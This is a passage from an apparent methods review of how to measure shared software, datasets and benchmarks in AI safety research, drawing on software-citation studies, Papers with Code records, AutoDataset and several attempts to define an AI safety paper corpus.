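Even perfect extraction can't find a tool that a paper never mentions. Mockus describes a 2011 study in which Howison and Herbsleb used 28 interviews to trace the software behind three papers in physics, structural biology and microbiology. They found essential tools that the researchers routinely used but never cited, including a software collection that served more than 140 laboratories.

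Mockus tried to study this gap on a much larger scale by combining World of Code, a nearly complete copy of the public history of software projects, with two databases of research papers. Of the 71.1 million links in the resulting network, about 49.2 million are dependencies between software projects. Only 1.4 million run from a paper to a project it names, and another 2.4 million run from a project to a paper it cites.

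Mockus then counted how many other projects directly depend on each of 18,247 scientific software projects. PyTorch came first with 12,864. Others near the top were seaborn, a library for drawing charts, with 6,563, and einops, a library for rearranging arrays of numbers, with 1,567. He argues that science relies heavily on libraries like these but that papers rarely cite them.

The first half of that argument is plausible, but the counts are indirect evidence. They cover all public software, not only code written for research. CIRCL, a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare, ranked second with 9,459 dependent projects, few of which are likely to be scientific. The network also can't show how often papers name PyTorch, because it misses so many links between papers and software.

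Mockus showed this with the hand-labelled SoftCite corpus. Of the SoftCite articles also in the database he had searched, 65 mentioned at least one open-source tool, but his network linked none of them to the tool's code. If it linked even 5% of such papers, it would miss all 65 only about 4% of the time, so its recall on articles like these is probably very low.

The main reason is that his links came mostly from abstracts, reference lists and the web addresses listed for papers, while the SoftCite annotators found software in the full text. The age of the articles probably made the result worse. They all date from 2010 or earlier, and GitHub opened only in 2008, so few of them could have linked to a project there. Recent AI papers often include a GitHub link, so a similar network might do much better on them.

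Any network of public code would miss some software. About 20% of the mentions in SoftCite name proprietary programs such as SPSS and MATLAB, which have no public repository. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a laboratory's private testing system.

Mockus also asked whether software that many projects depend on comes with highly cited papers. He measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The answer depended on how he matched a project to a paper:

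| How he matched projects with papers | Projects | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A paper names the project | 137 | 0.05 |
| The project lists the paper's identifier | 1,067 | 0.13 |
| A paper names the project, with links added from CZ Software Mentions | 441 | 0.14 |
| The project has its own paper in the *Journal of Open Source Software* | 473 | 0.35 |

The first two methods both give positive correlations, although the abstract says the sign changes between them. They differ in that the 95% confidence interval for the smaller sample, −0.11 to 0.20, includes zero. After adding more links and getting a correlation of 0.14, Mockus concluded that the earlier result was due to too little data. The relationship therefore looks positive but fairly weak, and a library's citation count is a poor proxy for the number of projects that depend on it.

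### Packages hidden beneath other packages

Researchers can also use software without knowing it. Someone who installs one package usually gets several others that it needs to run, and those may need others in turn. Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Open Source Software*, traced these chains of dependencies for packages named in 2.4 million biomedical papers. They used mentions from CZ Software Mentions and dependency records from the package collections PyPI (for Python), CRAN and Bioconductor (both for R).

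Brown and colleagues scored the packages with Katz centrality, which passes importance down the chain. In its usual form, the score of package *i* is

x_i = β + α Σ w_ji x_j

The index *j* runs over the papers that name the package and the packages that require it. The starting score β is 1, and α reduces the importance passed along at each step. The weight w_ji is 1 in the simplest version, and another version gives more weight to papers with more citations.

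Suppose α is 0.1 and 100 papers name package A, which needs package B. Each paper has a score of 1, so A scores 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. If nothing else uses B and no paper names it, B scores 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1. This score is well above the minimum of 1, although a search of the papers would never find B.

| Collection | Packages | Never named, only required by others | Median mentions | Most mentions |
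|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioconductor | 1,018 | 5% | 24 | 21,257 |
| CRAN | 3,594 | 11% | 9 | 21,960 |
| PyPI | 5,596 | 14% | 4 | 20,322 |

Brown and colleagues call packages that are central but seldom mentioned "Nebraska" packages, after a cartoon in which all modern infrastructure rests on a project that one person in Nebraska maintains without thanks. Mockus lists several of their examples, including isoband, which no paper in the data names, and vctrs, which only two name. Both are in about the top 1% for centrality. GSVA and MAST have the opposite pattern. Papers mention each of them between 2,000 and 3,000 times, but both are below the median for centrality because little other software relies on them.

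Confusion between names probably distorts some of the scores. PRISMA ranks among the three most central packages in CRAN largely because so many papers mention it, but most of those papers probably mean the popular PRISMA checklist for reporting systematic reviews. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping of names needs improvement. They also took dependencies from each package's latest release as of October 2023, which may not be the version a researcher ran.

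Hidden packages matter a great deal to funders, since a fault in one could affect thousands of studies, but they matter much less for measuring convergence. Two AI safety groups have not chosen a common method just because their software relies on the same text-handling package. Counting every dependency would make almost any two Python projects look alike. The software that researchers chose themselves is more useful evidence, whether or not they named it in the paper.

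### Reading the code

Many AI papers link to the authors' code, which often records those choices. A Python project usually has a dependency file that lists the packages to install, and its programs contain import statements that load the packages they need. A study of shared tools could use both:

1. Find the repository that holds the paper's own code.
2. Go back to the version from around the time the paper came out.
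3. Read the dependency file and the import statements.
4. Convert the names in the code to package names. For example, programs load the package scikit-learn under the name `sklearn`.
5. Remove packages that are too general to show a shared method, such as PyTorch.

The first step still requires telling use from mention, because a link in a paper may lead to the authors' own code, a tool they used or a rival's project. *OpenDORS* (2025), a dataset of research software, collects repository addresses from papers because finding repositories by software name had proved unreliable. This avoids ambiguous names, but someone still has to work out whose code is at each address.

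Once a program has the right repository, it can use the code to identify tools that are hard to identify from the paper's text. The code can show that the authors used TransformerLens even if the paper never mentions it. It also helps when a tool's name is an ordinary word. Python code imports Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, as `inspect_ai`, while `inspect` is an unrelated module that comes with Python. The dependency file may also give an exact version, such as `transformer-lens==2.0.0`, which matters because version 3.0 changed how the library loads models by default.

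Imports reveal less about datasets and language models. Authors often load these through a general library, so a program has to look for the name inside the command, such as `load_dataset("truthful_qa")`. Techniques are even harder to detect in code, because authors can write activation patching in a few lines of their own without using its name. In that case, the paper is the better source.

Code can also list software that the researchers never used. Some researchers create a dependency file by listing everything installed on their computer, including packages left over from other projects. Others start from a copy of someone else's repository and keep its whole dependency list. An import statement is stronger evidence of use than a line in a dependency file, but it may be in an old script that contributed nothing to the paper. Conversely, if researchers paste a library's source code into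 their own project, the library may not appear in either the dependency file or the import statements.

The larger gap is papers with no public code. Some are theoretical and may have no code to release, while others report experiments that companies run on private systems. A company may also publish the code for its analysis but leave out the internal tools that produced the data.

This can leave a wide range of possible answers. Suppose 60% of AI safety papers have public code and 20% of those, or 12% of all papers, use TransformerLens. The total is 12% if none of the other papers use the library and 52% if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, and the text of the papers without code would narrow the range, but those papers may not use the same tools as papers with code. A change in who publishes code could also look like a change in which tools the field uses.

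For papers with public code, comparing a search of the text with a search of the code gives an estimate of how much each one misses. Suppose the text search finds 60 papers that used TransformerLens, the code search finds 80, and 48 papers are in both groups. The text search found 48 of the 80 papers identified from code, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the papers that used the library, the total is 60 / 0.6, or 100. The two searches together found 92, so about eight papers are missing from both.

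This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, works only if neither source contains many false uses. It also assumes that authors who leave clear evidence in their code are no more likely than others to name the tool in the paper. Careful authors probably do both, which would make the estimate too low. A researcher could check the estimate by taking a random sample of papers, including some without published code, and asking their authors what they ran.

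## Papers with Code and its successors

A study of shared methods can also use records that people have already made. Papers with Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark scores. It closed in July 2025, and an engineer at Hugging Face launched a successor in May 2026.

A website like this is a registry. Each record, or *registry link*, is a claim by a person or a program that a paper has certain code or reports a certain score on a certain task and dataset. An invented example is "this paper's model scored 61% on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark". Unlike an extracted mention, the link doesn't depend on how the paper spelled the benchmark's name, because whoever adds it picks the benchmark from a list. A reported score is also good evidence that the authors ran the benchmark. But if nobody adds the link, the registry looks the same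 as if the authors had never used TruthfulQA.

### Volunteers, keyword searches and AxCell

Volunteers started many of the records. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that anyone could add a task or a benchmark result, as long as the result was in a public preprint, conference paper or journal article. Once someone had added a dataset, the site searched arXiv for its name to find other papers that used it. This search could link a paper to a dataset just because the name appeared several times, so some of the site's recorded "uses" are only mentions. The site kept links to code as separate records, which also showed whether a repository was the paper's official one.

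Typing in scores by hand was slow, so the site's team built a program to help. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, describe how it extracts results from the LaTeX source of a paper:

1. It sorts the tables into main results, comparisons between variants of the authors' own method, and irrelevant tables.
2. It labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a cited model or something else. To do this, it searches the paper for sentences that contain the cell's text, then hides the name in those sentences so that it can't rely on having memorised it.
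3. For each number, it gathers clues from the row and column, the caption, the passages that refer to the table, the abstract and the rest of the paper.
4. It uses the clues to match the number to a leaderboard, which is a combination of a task, a dataset and a metric.
5. It removes uncertain matches and results for cited models, then keeps only the best remaining result for each leaderboard.

The matching in step 4 uses Bayes' rule and treats the clues as independent. If *k* is a leaderboard and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the clues, then

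P(k | clues) ∝ P(k) × P(e₁ | k) × P(e₂ | k) × …

AxCell gives less weight to a word that matches many datasets. If five datasets have "English" in their names, the word counts a fifth as much toward each as a word that matches only one dataset, before AxCell allows for chance matches.

AxCell was not accurate enough to run unsupervised. When it had to get the task, dataset, metric and score all correct, its precision was 37%, its recall 23% and its F1 29%. The test covered only 2,802 of the 5,406 results that people had labelled, because it left out results from leaderboards that were not on AxCell's list. AxCell therefore found only about 12% of all the labelled results.

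Much of the difficulty was in extracting the papers' reported scores, which a study of convergence doesn't need. On a smaller test of language-processing papers, AxCell's F1 was 26% for complete records but 62% when the extracted score didn't have to be right.

The site therefore used AxCell to assist people. A person selected a cell in a results table, and the program suggested five leaderboards. With correctly labelled tables and hand-written lists of clue words, the five suggestions included the right leaderboard 85% of the time for speech recognition and 97% of the time for semantic segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions).

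AxCell's last step removes results for cited models, which excludes scores copied from earlier papers. But many AI safety papers test existing language models without introducing their own. If AxCell correctly labelled every model in such a paper as cited, it would discard all the paper's results.

### What the tables contained

*CoCon* (Saier, Dong and Färber, 2023) turned the site's data into a network of papers and the things they used. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds the final data, in files from the end of July 2025.

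| Records | CoCon (2023) | Archive (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 340,965 | about 576,000 |
| Datasets | 7,592 | about 15,000 |
| Methods | 2,026 | about 8,730 |
| Tasks | 3,389 | no separate table |
| Models | 22,189 | no separate table |
| Links from papers to code | not included | about 300,000 |

The archive also has about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables, which contain the benchmark scores. Comparing the two columns does not cleanly measure growth, because Saier and colleagues restructured the data. The registry has enough code links to cover only about half of its papers, even if every link belongs to a different paper.

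A count based on the model names in these records would understate how many models researchers share. Of the models in CoCon, 72% have only one link. Saier and colleagues explain that the site took model names from results tables, where authors often use labels that make sense only within their own experiment.

Saier and colleagues describe their network as recording use rather than mentions, but that is too strong for the dataset links, given how the site's keyword search worked. Koch and colleagues tried to remove false uses by requiring a paper and a dataset to share at least one task label. In one analysis, this cut recorded uses from 78,289 to 43,140.

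### What the records showed about shared datasets

Koch and colleagues used the data to examine whether researchers working on the same task were settling on the same datasets. They studied 133 tasks, such as image generation and face recognition, from 2015 to 2020. For each task and year they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when every paper uses the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 over the period. The change was smaller in language processing, where both its size and its direction depended on the statistical model.

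Researchers often borrowed these popular datasets from other tasks. In the median task, 62.5% of the distinct datasets had been created for that task, but 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets created for a different one. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.5% of its papers testing models on datasets designed for image generation. Language processing again differed, with borrowed datasets making up 27.4% of use in its median task.

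AI safety papers may also use general benchmarks that a catalogue of safety benchmarks, such as Solanke's, leaves out. A fair count of shared benchmarks would have to include them.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) found a similar pattern in 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets were used by as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of vision datasets were used by as many as the other 95%.

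Some of that inequality comes from age, because older datasets have had longer to collect users. Ott and colleagues also looked only at datasets whose first results dated from 2018. Among those, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision were used as much as all the others combined. Use was still very uneven, but these figures are a fairer measure of how far researchers favoured some datasets over others of the same age.

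Both studies cover machine learning before ChatGPT, so their findings may not apply to current research on language models. They also provide little evidence about small fields. Koch and colleagues left out tasks with few papers because the Gini coefficient is unreliable in small samples. When they added every subtask, the median task had seven papers across all years, and they advised against interpreting the results. Many AI safety tasks would probably have been about as small.

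### Which papers and results were missing

Koch and colleagues checked the site's coverage against 46,774 papers published at ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020. The site listed 58.9% of them, but those papers had received 89.3% of the citations. Coverage rose from 38.9% for 2015 papers to 68.8% for 2020 papers.

This change in coverage probably didn't cause the rise in concentration. Most of the missing papers had few citations, and if they also tended to use less popular datasets, leaving them out would have made the field look more concentrated than it was. That bias would have been strongest in the early years, when more papers were missing, so better coverage should have lowered the Gini coefficient over time.

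A paper could also be on the site without its results. To estimate how many results were missing, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers and found 14 that reported the best result so far on a benchmark. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain such a result, but the site had recorded them for only 95, or about a third. Because this estimate is based on just 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 54%.

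Coverage of ordinary results was probably worse. The site existed largely to show which method was best at each task, so volunteers had more reason to enter a new record than a middling score. The same check confirmed that citations are a poor measure of benchmark use, because only a small fraction of citing papers reported a score on the benchmark.

The site's design favoured leaderboard research in other ways too. A result needed a task, a dataset and a metric to appear in the evaluation tables. The keyword search looked only for datasets that somebody had already added, and AxCell matched results only to existing leaderboards.

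Papers with Code could still list a paper without a leaderboard score, with its title, abstract, code link and perhaps a method tag. But its evaluation tables would omit a mathematical argument about AI systems that resist correction, or a close study of how one language model represents deception. They would also usually omit a paper that tested models on questions its authors had written for that paper.

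An invented example shows how much this could distort a count. Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 30 report benchmark scores, and 18 of those 30 use TruthfulQA. The registry records 20 of the 30, including 12 that use TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA then appears in 60% of the registry's papers, but only 18% of the field's papers use it.

### AI safety in the archive

None of these studies counts AI safety separately. Koch and colleagues compared vision, language and general methodology, while Ott and colleagues covered only vision and language. *Vygotsky Distance* (Surkov and Yamshchikov, 2024) divides the site's tasks among 16 areas of machine learning, with vision the largest and language second at 23% of the tasks. Safety benchmarks for language models could easily be scattered among the language tasks, so counting them would require a list of benchmark names to search for.

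Solanke's catalogue would be a good starting list of benchmarks to search for. The search should record whether each benchmark has an entry, how many papers link to it and how many of those have a score, because a benchmark can have a page that almost nobody kept up to date. Methods would need a separate list with terms such as "activation patching" and "sparse autoencoder".

Some of the tools that matter most to AI safety can't appear in such a count. Petri and Bloom came out after the period the archive covers. TransformerLens is older, but the site had no main type for software libraries, only for datasets, methods, models and tasks. The code links might lead to repositories that use TransformerLens, but a program would have to read the code to detect that use.

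### The closure and the relaunch

The site seems to have closed with little warning. Arnaud, a researcher, reports in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, that datasets he had uploaded were gone. He had received no notice and could find no announcement from either organisation.

The decline may have started earlier. In nielz_r's *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter says he arranged Facebook's purchase of the site and managed its team afterwards. He writes that the company, now Meta, abandoned the original mission and let the site "rot". If volunteers and staff were adding fewer results during that period, benchmarks could appear to lose users in the archive's last years when only the record-keeping had slowed.

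Delays in adding papers have the same effect. Ott and colleagues found that the number of apparently abandoned benchmarks was highest in 2021, the last year they covered, and thought this was partly due to the cutoff date.

Niels Rogge, a Hugging Face engineer, launched the new site in mid-May 2026 at a slightly different address, paperswithcode.co. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge was checking the results himself. He began with prominent papers he knew had the best results in their area, such as those on the Qwen language models. By late May the site had about 3,000 results, according to Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). He was starting with models supported by Hugging Face's Transformers library.

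The new site also accepts blog posts, code repositories and papers from outside arXiv. When somebody submits one, AI adds the tasks, methods, code link and results. This could help the site cover AI safety research, which researchers often publish on their own websites, but someone still has to submit the work.

Joining the old and new records into one time series would be a mistake. The data up to July 2025 reflect what volunteers and keyword searches added over many years, while the new data began with papers that one engineer considered important. Developers of leading models tend to report scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so a concentration index would probably jump in 2026 even if researchers' practices had not changed. The new site may later add papers from the ten-month gap, but the old and new records would still not be comparable.

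A researcher could measure the size of the break by running the new site's agents on a random sample of papers from the old archive. If the agents found TruthfulQA scores in 40 of those papers and the old site had recorded them in only 15, the two periods would need separate analysis. For a trend that spans July 2025, running a single extraction program on papers from every year would be safer than using either site's records.

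Users of the new site should also keep dated copies of its data. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reported in September that the chip company Nvidia will acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The acquisition may not affect the site, but the site's predecessor declined under a large owner, and Hugging Face also hosts the archive.

### AutoDataset and other automatic records

A registry can avoid relying on volunteers by applying the same program to every new paper. *AutoDataset* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for papers that introduce datasets, covering new arXiv papers in six areas of computer science. A small language model classifies each paper as releasing a dataset or not, based on its title and abstract, with an F1 of 0.94. GROBID then converts the selected PDFs to text, and a second model identifies the sentences that describe the dataset, with an F1 of 0.86. The system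 drops any paper in which the second model finds no such sentences.

The system then looks for the dataset's web address. It scores each link in the paper, for example adding 10 points for a dataset page on Hugging Face and subtracting 4 for the front page of a GitHub repository. It also subtracts 3 points if the nearby text contains both "we evaluate on" and "dataset", since those words suggest the authors used somebody else's data. A language model can make the final choice among the highest-scoring links.

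Yang and colleagues count 2,865 papers that introduced datasets in 2020 and 8,566 in 2025. These totals include false positives because they come from the first model alone, without the second check. They are also not adjusted for the number of papers submitted, so some of the increase must come from the growth of arXiv itself.

| | Papers with Code, until 2025 | Relaunched site, 2026 | AutoDataset |
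|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what adds records | Volunteers, keyword searches, AxCell with human review | AI agents, with checks by Rogge | Small language models |
| Which papers come first | Those that volunteers choose | Prominent papers | All new arXiv papers in six areas |
| Shows who created a dataset | Often | Not its main purpose | Yes |
| Shows who used a dataset | Yes, with gaps | Yes, for papers with results | No |

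AutoDataset treats papers evenly, so it is better suited to tracking change than a registry that starts with famous ones. But its six areas include neither arXiv's machine learning category nor its security category, where many AI safety papers appear. Authors can list a paper in several categories, so the system will catch some of these papers and miss others.

The bigger limitation is that AutoDataset records only who introduced a dataset, so it can't show whether researchers are settling on the same ones. Yang and colleagues mention another system, ChatPD, that uses language models to build a network of papers and datasets, which is closer to what a study of convergence needs. Another option is to search the full text of AI safety papers for each dataset name in AutoDataset's records, then check whether the authors ran it. This would first require merging duplicate records, because Yang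 and colleagues left stronger matching across papers for future work.

One commenter in the Hacker News discussion offers a much simpler tool for finding papers with code. It lists new arXiv papers that link to a site such as GitHub, which it finds by searching for the web address alone. It doesn't try to identify whose code is linked, but it applies the same rule to obscure and famous papers.

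## Which papers count as AI safety research, and what has been measured in them

The apparent size of AI safety research can change about a hundredfold depending on which papers are counted. ETO's *AI safety*, a statistics page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 articles by authors at US organisations from 2019 to 2024. It gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 tracker of three leading machine-learning conferences, counts 585 safety papers for the same years.

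The two figures differ because ETO covers far more than three conferences, and they could lead to very different conclusions about a shared tool. If 100 of the 585 conference papers used TruthfulQA, it would look like one of the field's standard tests, but even 1,000 papers using it would be less than 2% of the 56,000 articles.

### Searching for keywords

The simplest way to decide which papers count is to search for a list of terms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Some of the safety terms, such as "shutdown problem", rarely appear outside the field, but others, including "testing", "validation" and "interpretability", are common throughout machine learning. Dropping "interpretability" would exclude a lot of general research on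 explaining models' predictions, but also safety papers that don't use a narrower term such as "mechanistic interpretability".

Roytburg and Miller tested their lists on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety terms matched 90.7% of the safety papers and 41.3% of the others. Ethics papers probably caused most of the false matches, because they share much of their vocabulary with safety papers. The false match rate for papers on neither topic must be much lower, because only 13% of the NeurIPS papers in the full collection matched either list. The 90.7% may be too high, since the safety papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the search terms.

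Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then screened the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matching papers and kept 6,442. In a sample of 120 decisions, two annotators agreed with the model on 109 and 113, about as often as they agreed with each other (111). This second filter removes false matches but cannot add papers that contain none of the search terms. The search is most likely to miss papers about techniques with new names, which are important for seeing whether a method is spreading.

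Keyword searches can also return too many papers to check. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, searched Semantic Scholar for papers on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. They got about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the problem only as background, so they used four curated lists of papers on GitHub instead.

### Training a classifier on known papers

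A program can also learn from examples to recognize safety papers. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 arXiv papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the problem. The number of arXiv papers in the collection fell sharply after 2019, while the number of posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues had built their list of papers on a 2020 bibliography and suspected that it was missing recent ones.

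They trained a classifier to find the missing ones:

1. A language model called SPECTER turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers.
2. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, used those numbers to learn the difference between the alignment papers and 1,679 other AI papers that they cited.
3. The classifier scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, and Kirchner and colleagues kept those that scored above 75%.

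This added 4,621 papers and turned the decline after 2019 into rapid growth. A count of tools in the original collection could have made most of them appear to lose users only because the collection was out of date.

The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one of the cited papers, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four (an AUC of 0.75, where guessing would get 0.5). The cited papers are a hard test, since alignment researchers had found them relevant to their own work. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, a very easy test. Kirchner and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,621 added papers a person would accept. Their examples predate ChatGPT, so anyone reusing the classifier would need to add newer ones.

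### Selecting papers by hand or by citation

Selecting papers by hand allows definitions that search terms can't capture, such as those based on researchers' motives. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* covers research on the safety of transformative AI (AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did). One of the people behind it calls the papers by Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, "very borderline" because they would probably exist even if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. But motives are a poor criterion for counting tools, since two researchers can use the same method for different reasons.

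Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) built a corpus of 1,780 safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 383 from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which combined a structured search with following up references. They collected the other 1,397 by hand from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers. This brings in preprints that a list of conference papers would miss, but they acknowledge that their choice of groups may have biased the corpus. For example, if one prolific laboratory uses its own library in every paper, the library could look widely shared. Counting the groups that use a tool, as well as the papers, would reveal this.

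*What holds AI safety together?* uses only 200 papers, from 2015 to 2025. Its authors, social science PhD students, wanted to capture what practitioners see as the canon. They avoided keyword searches because they worried these would misrepresent such a fragmented field. Commenters objected that 200 was too few, and one pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. A canon is also a poor sample for measuring shared tools, because papers often enter it by introducing something new, while most people who adopt that work write ordinary papers that never appear on a reading list.

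*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a larger database. Its author started with about 350 papers, taken from existing lists and from searches by Claude, Anthropic's language model, then added about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those 350 to the pool of candidates. Claude read about 3,000 of the candidates that it confidently classed as AI safety, and the database now has close to 4,000 papers.

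This method can find papers with unfamiliar vocabulary, but it can also make research methods look more widely shared than they are. Suppose the paper that introduced TruthfulQA is among the original 350. Any paper that uses the benchmark and cites that paper then has one of the three citations it needs to enter the database. A paper that uses its own test questions doesn't gain a citation this way, so the database would overstate how much the field shares TruthfulQA.

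### The 2026 conference tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences since 2019. The model read each paper's title and abstract and applied a written definition to put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

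| Conference year | Share classed as safety | Classed as safety | All papers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The tracker's team published the model's instructions and its reason for each decision, but no error rate. In 2019, the model wrongly admitted at most 0.3% of papers, even if all nine of that year's safety papers were mistakes. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may be higher in recent years, because many more papers are now about language models and may mention a safety problem in passing. The table doesn't show how many safety papers the model missed.

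The definition of AI safety matters as much as the accuracy. The tracker's safety class excludes truthfulness, so many papers that use TruthfulQA may be missing from its safety corpus. Roytburg and Miller include "truthfulness" among their safety terms, and Chu and colleagues treat hallucination as a safety topic. TruthfulQA could therefore look standard in one corpus and marginal in another, even if both studies counted the papers that use it without error.

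The tracker excludes explainable AI but includes interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and the boundary between them is also unclear. The model sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields, of which interpretability is the largest.

| Subfield | Papers | Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
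| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subfield of AI safety from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. A change like this can make interpretability tools look more popular across the field even if no researcher has switched tools.

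Over 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the tracker has only about three years of useful data on shared tools. In 2019, two papers using the same library would have made up 22% of the corpus.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from papers without such a link. Newcomers might adopt the field's existing tools or bring their own from general machine learning, so a study of convergence could compare papers with and without a link.

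### What conference papers leave out

The tracker has only nine papers on control and five on model organisms. Control research looks for ways to prevent harm from an AI system that may be trying to cause it. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the misbehaviour. The tracker's team describes it as a measure of how safety is entering mainstream AI research, and notes that a large part of safety research appears in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. The low counts therefore don't show that few people work on these topics.

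The tracker also gives each paper only one subfield. If researchers train a model organism to test an interpretability technique, the tracker may list their paper only under interpretability.

Counting shared tools only in conference papers could bias the count in either direction. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied research on arXiv. If conferences also favour applied work, the count will overstate the field's dependence on shared software. But it could also understate that dependence, because it omits companies' and government institutes' reports on model tests, which may have used shared tools such as Petri and Inspect.

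Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because nobody has reviewed them. That hardly matters when counting tools, since an unreviewed paper can still show that its authors ran TransformerLens. Their other concern is more serious, because many preprints later appear at a conference and a study could count the same work twice. Matching titles would remove many duplicates, but not all. The tracker's team couldn't retrieve 45 ICML 2026 papers because their titles had changed significantly between the first and final versions.

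Forum posts are harder to include. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because they usually lack useful metadata. The citation-based database has few such posts, and its author was looking for a better way to add them after commenters complained.

Language models make it practical to include preprints. *The Guardrail*, a website for following safety research, uses Gemini 3 Flash to filter new arXiv papers every day. But if such a site upgrades its model or changes its instructions, its criteria for what counts as safety research may change too. The conference tracker avoids this by applying one model and one set of instructions to every year's papers.

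### What researchers have measured

| Study | Safety corpus | What it extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 forum posts, before the classifier | Topics and authors |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers, including ethics | Co-authors |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 papers | Co-authors and institutions |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1,780 papers, compared with 1,770 on ethics | Topics, risks and proposed remedies |
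| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 papers | Subfields, organisations and funders |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Close to 4,000 papers | Summaries, tags and authors |

None of these studies measures how many papers share a tool, dataset or method. Kirchner and colleagues came closest to asking about convergence when they discussed whether alignment research had yet settled on a dominant approach in Kuhn's sense. They grouped papers and posts with similar titles and abstracts into five clusters, but acknowledged that the number of clusters was partly subjective and that papers in the same cluster don't necessarily use similar methods. They also calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly researchers contributed papers, but not for how unevenly they used tools.

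Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links in their co-author network joined people from the same community, either safety or ethics. They also say that the two fields' empirical standards are almost entirely separate, with safety researchers relying on red teaming and ethics researchers on audits for bias. This may be true, but they didn't count which tests each community uses. Co-authorship doesn't show whether the two communities share methods, because researchers who have never written a paper together can use the same benchmark.

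Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics papers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but the two fields could address these concerns with different methods. The study used only titles and abstracts, which rarely name software.

The tracker's results on organisations depend heavily on how papers are counted. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any author's affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is credited most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in 10.

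### Two studies of safety benchmarks

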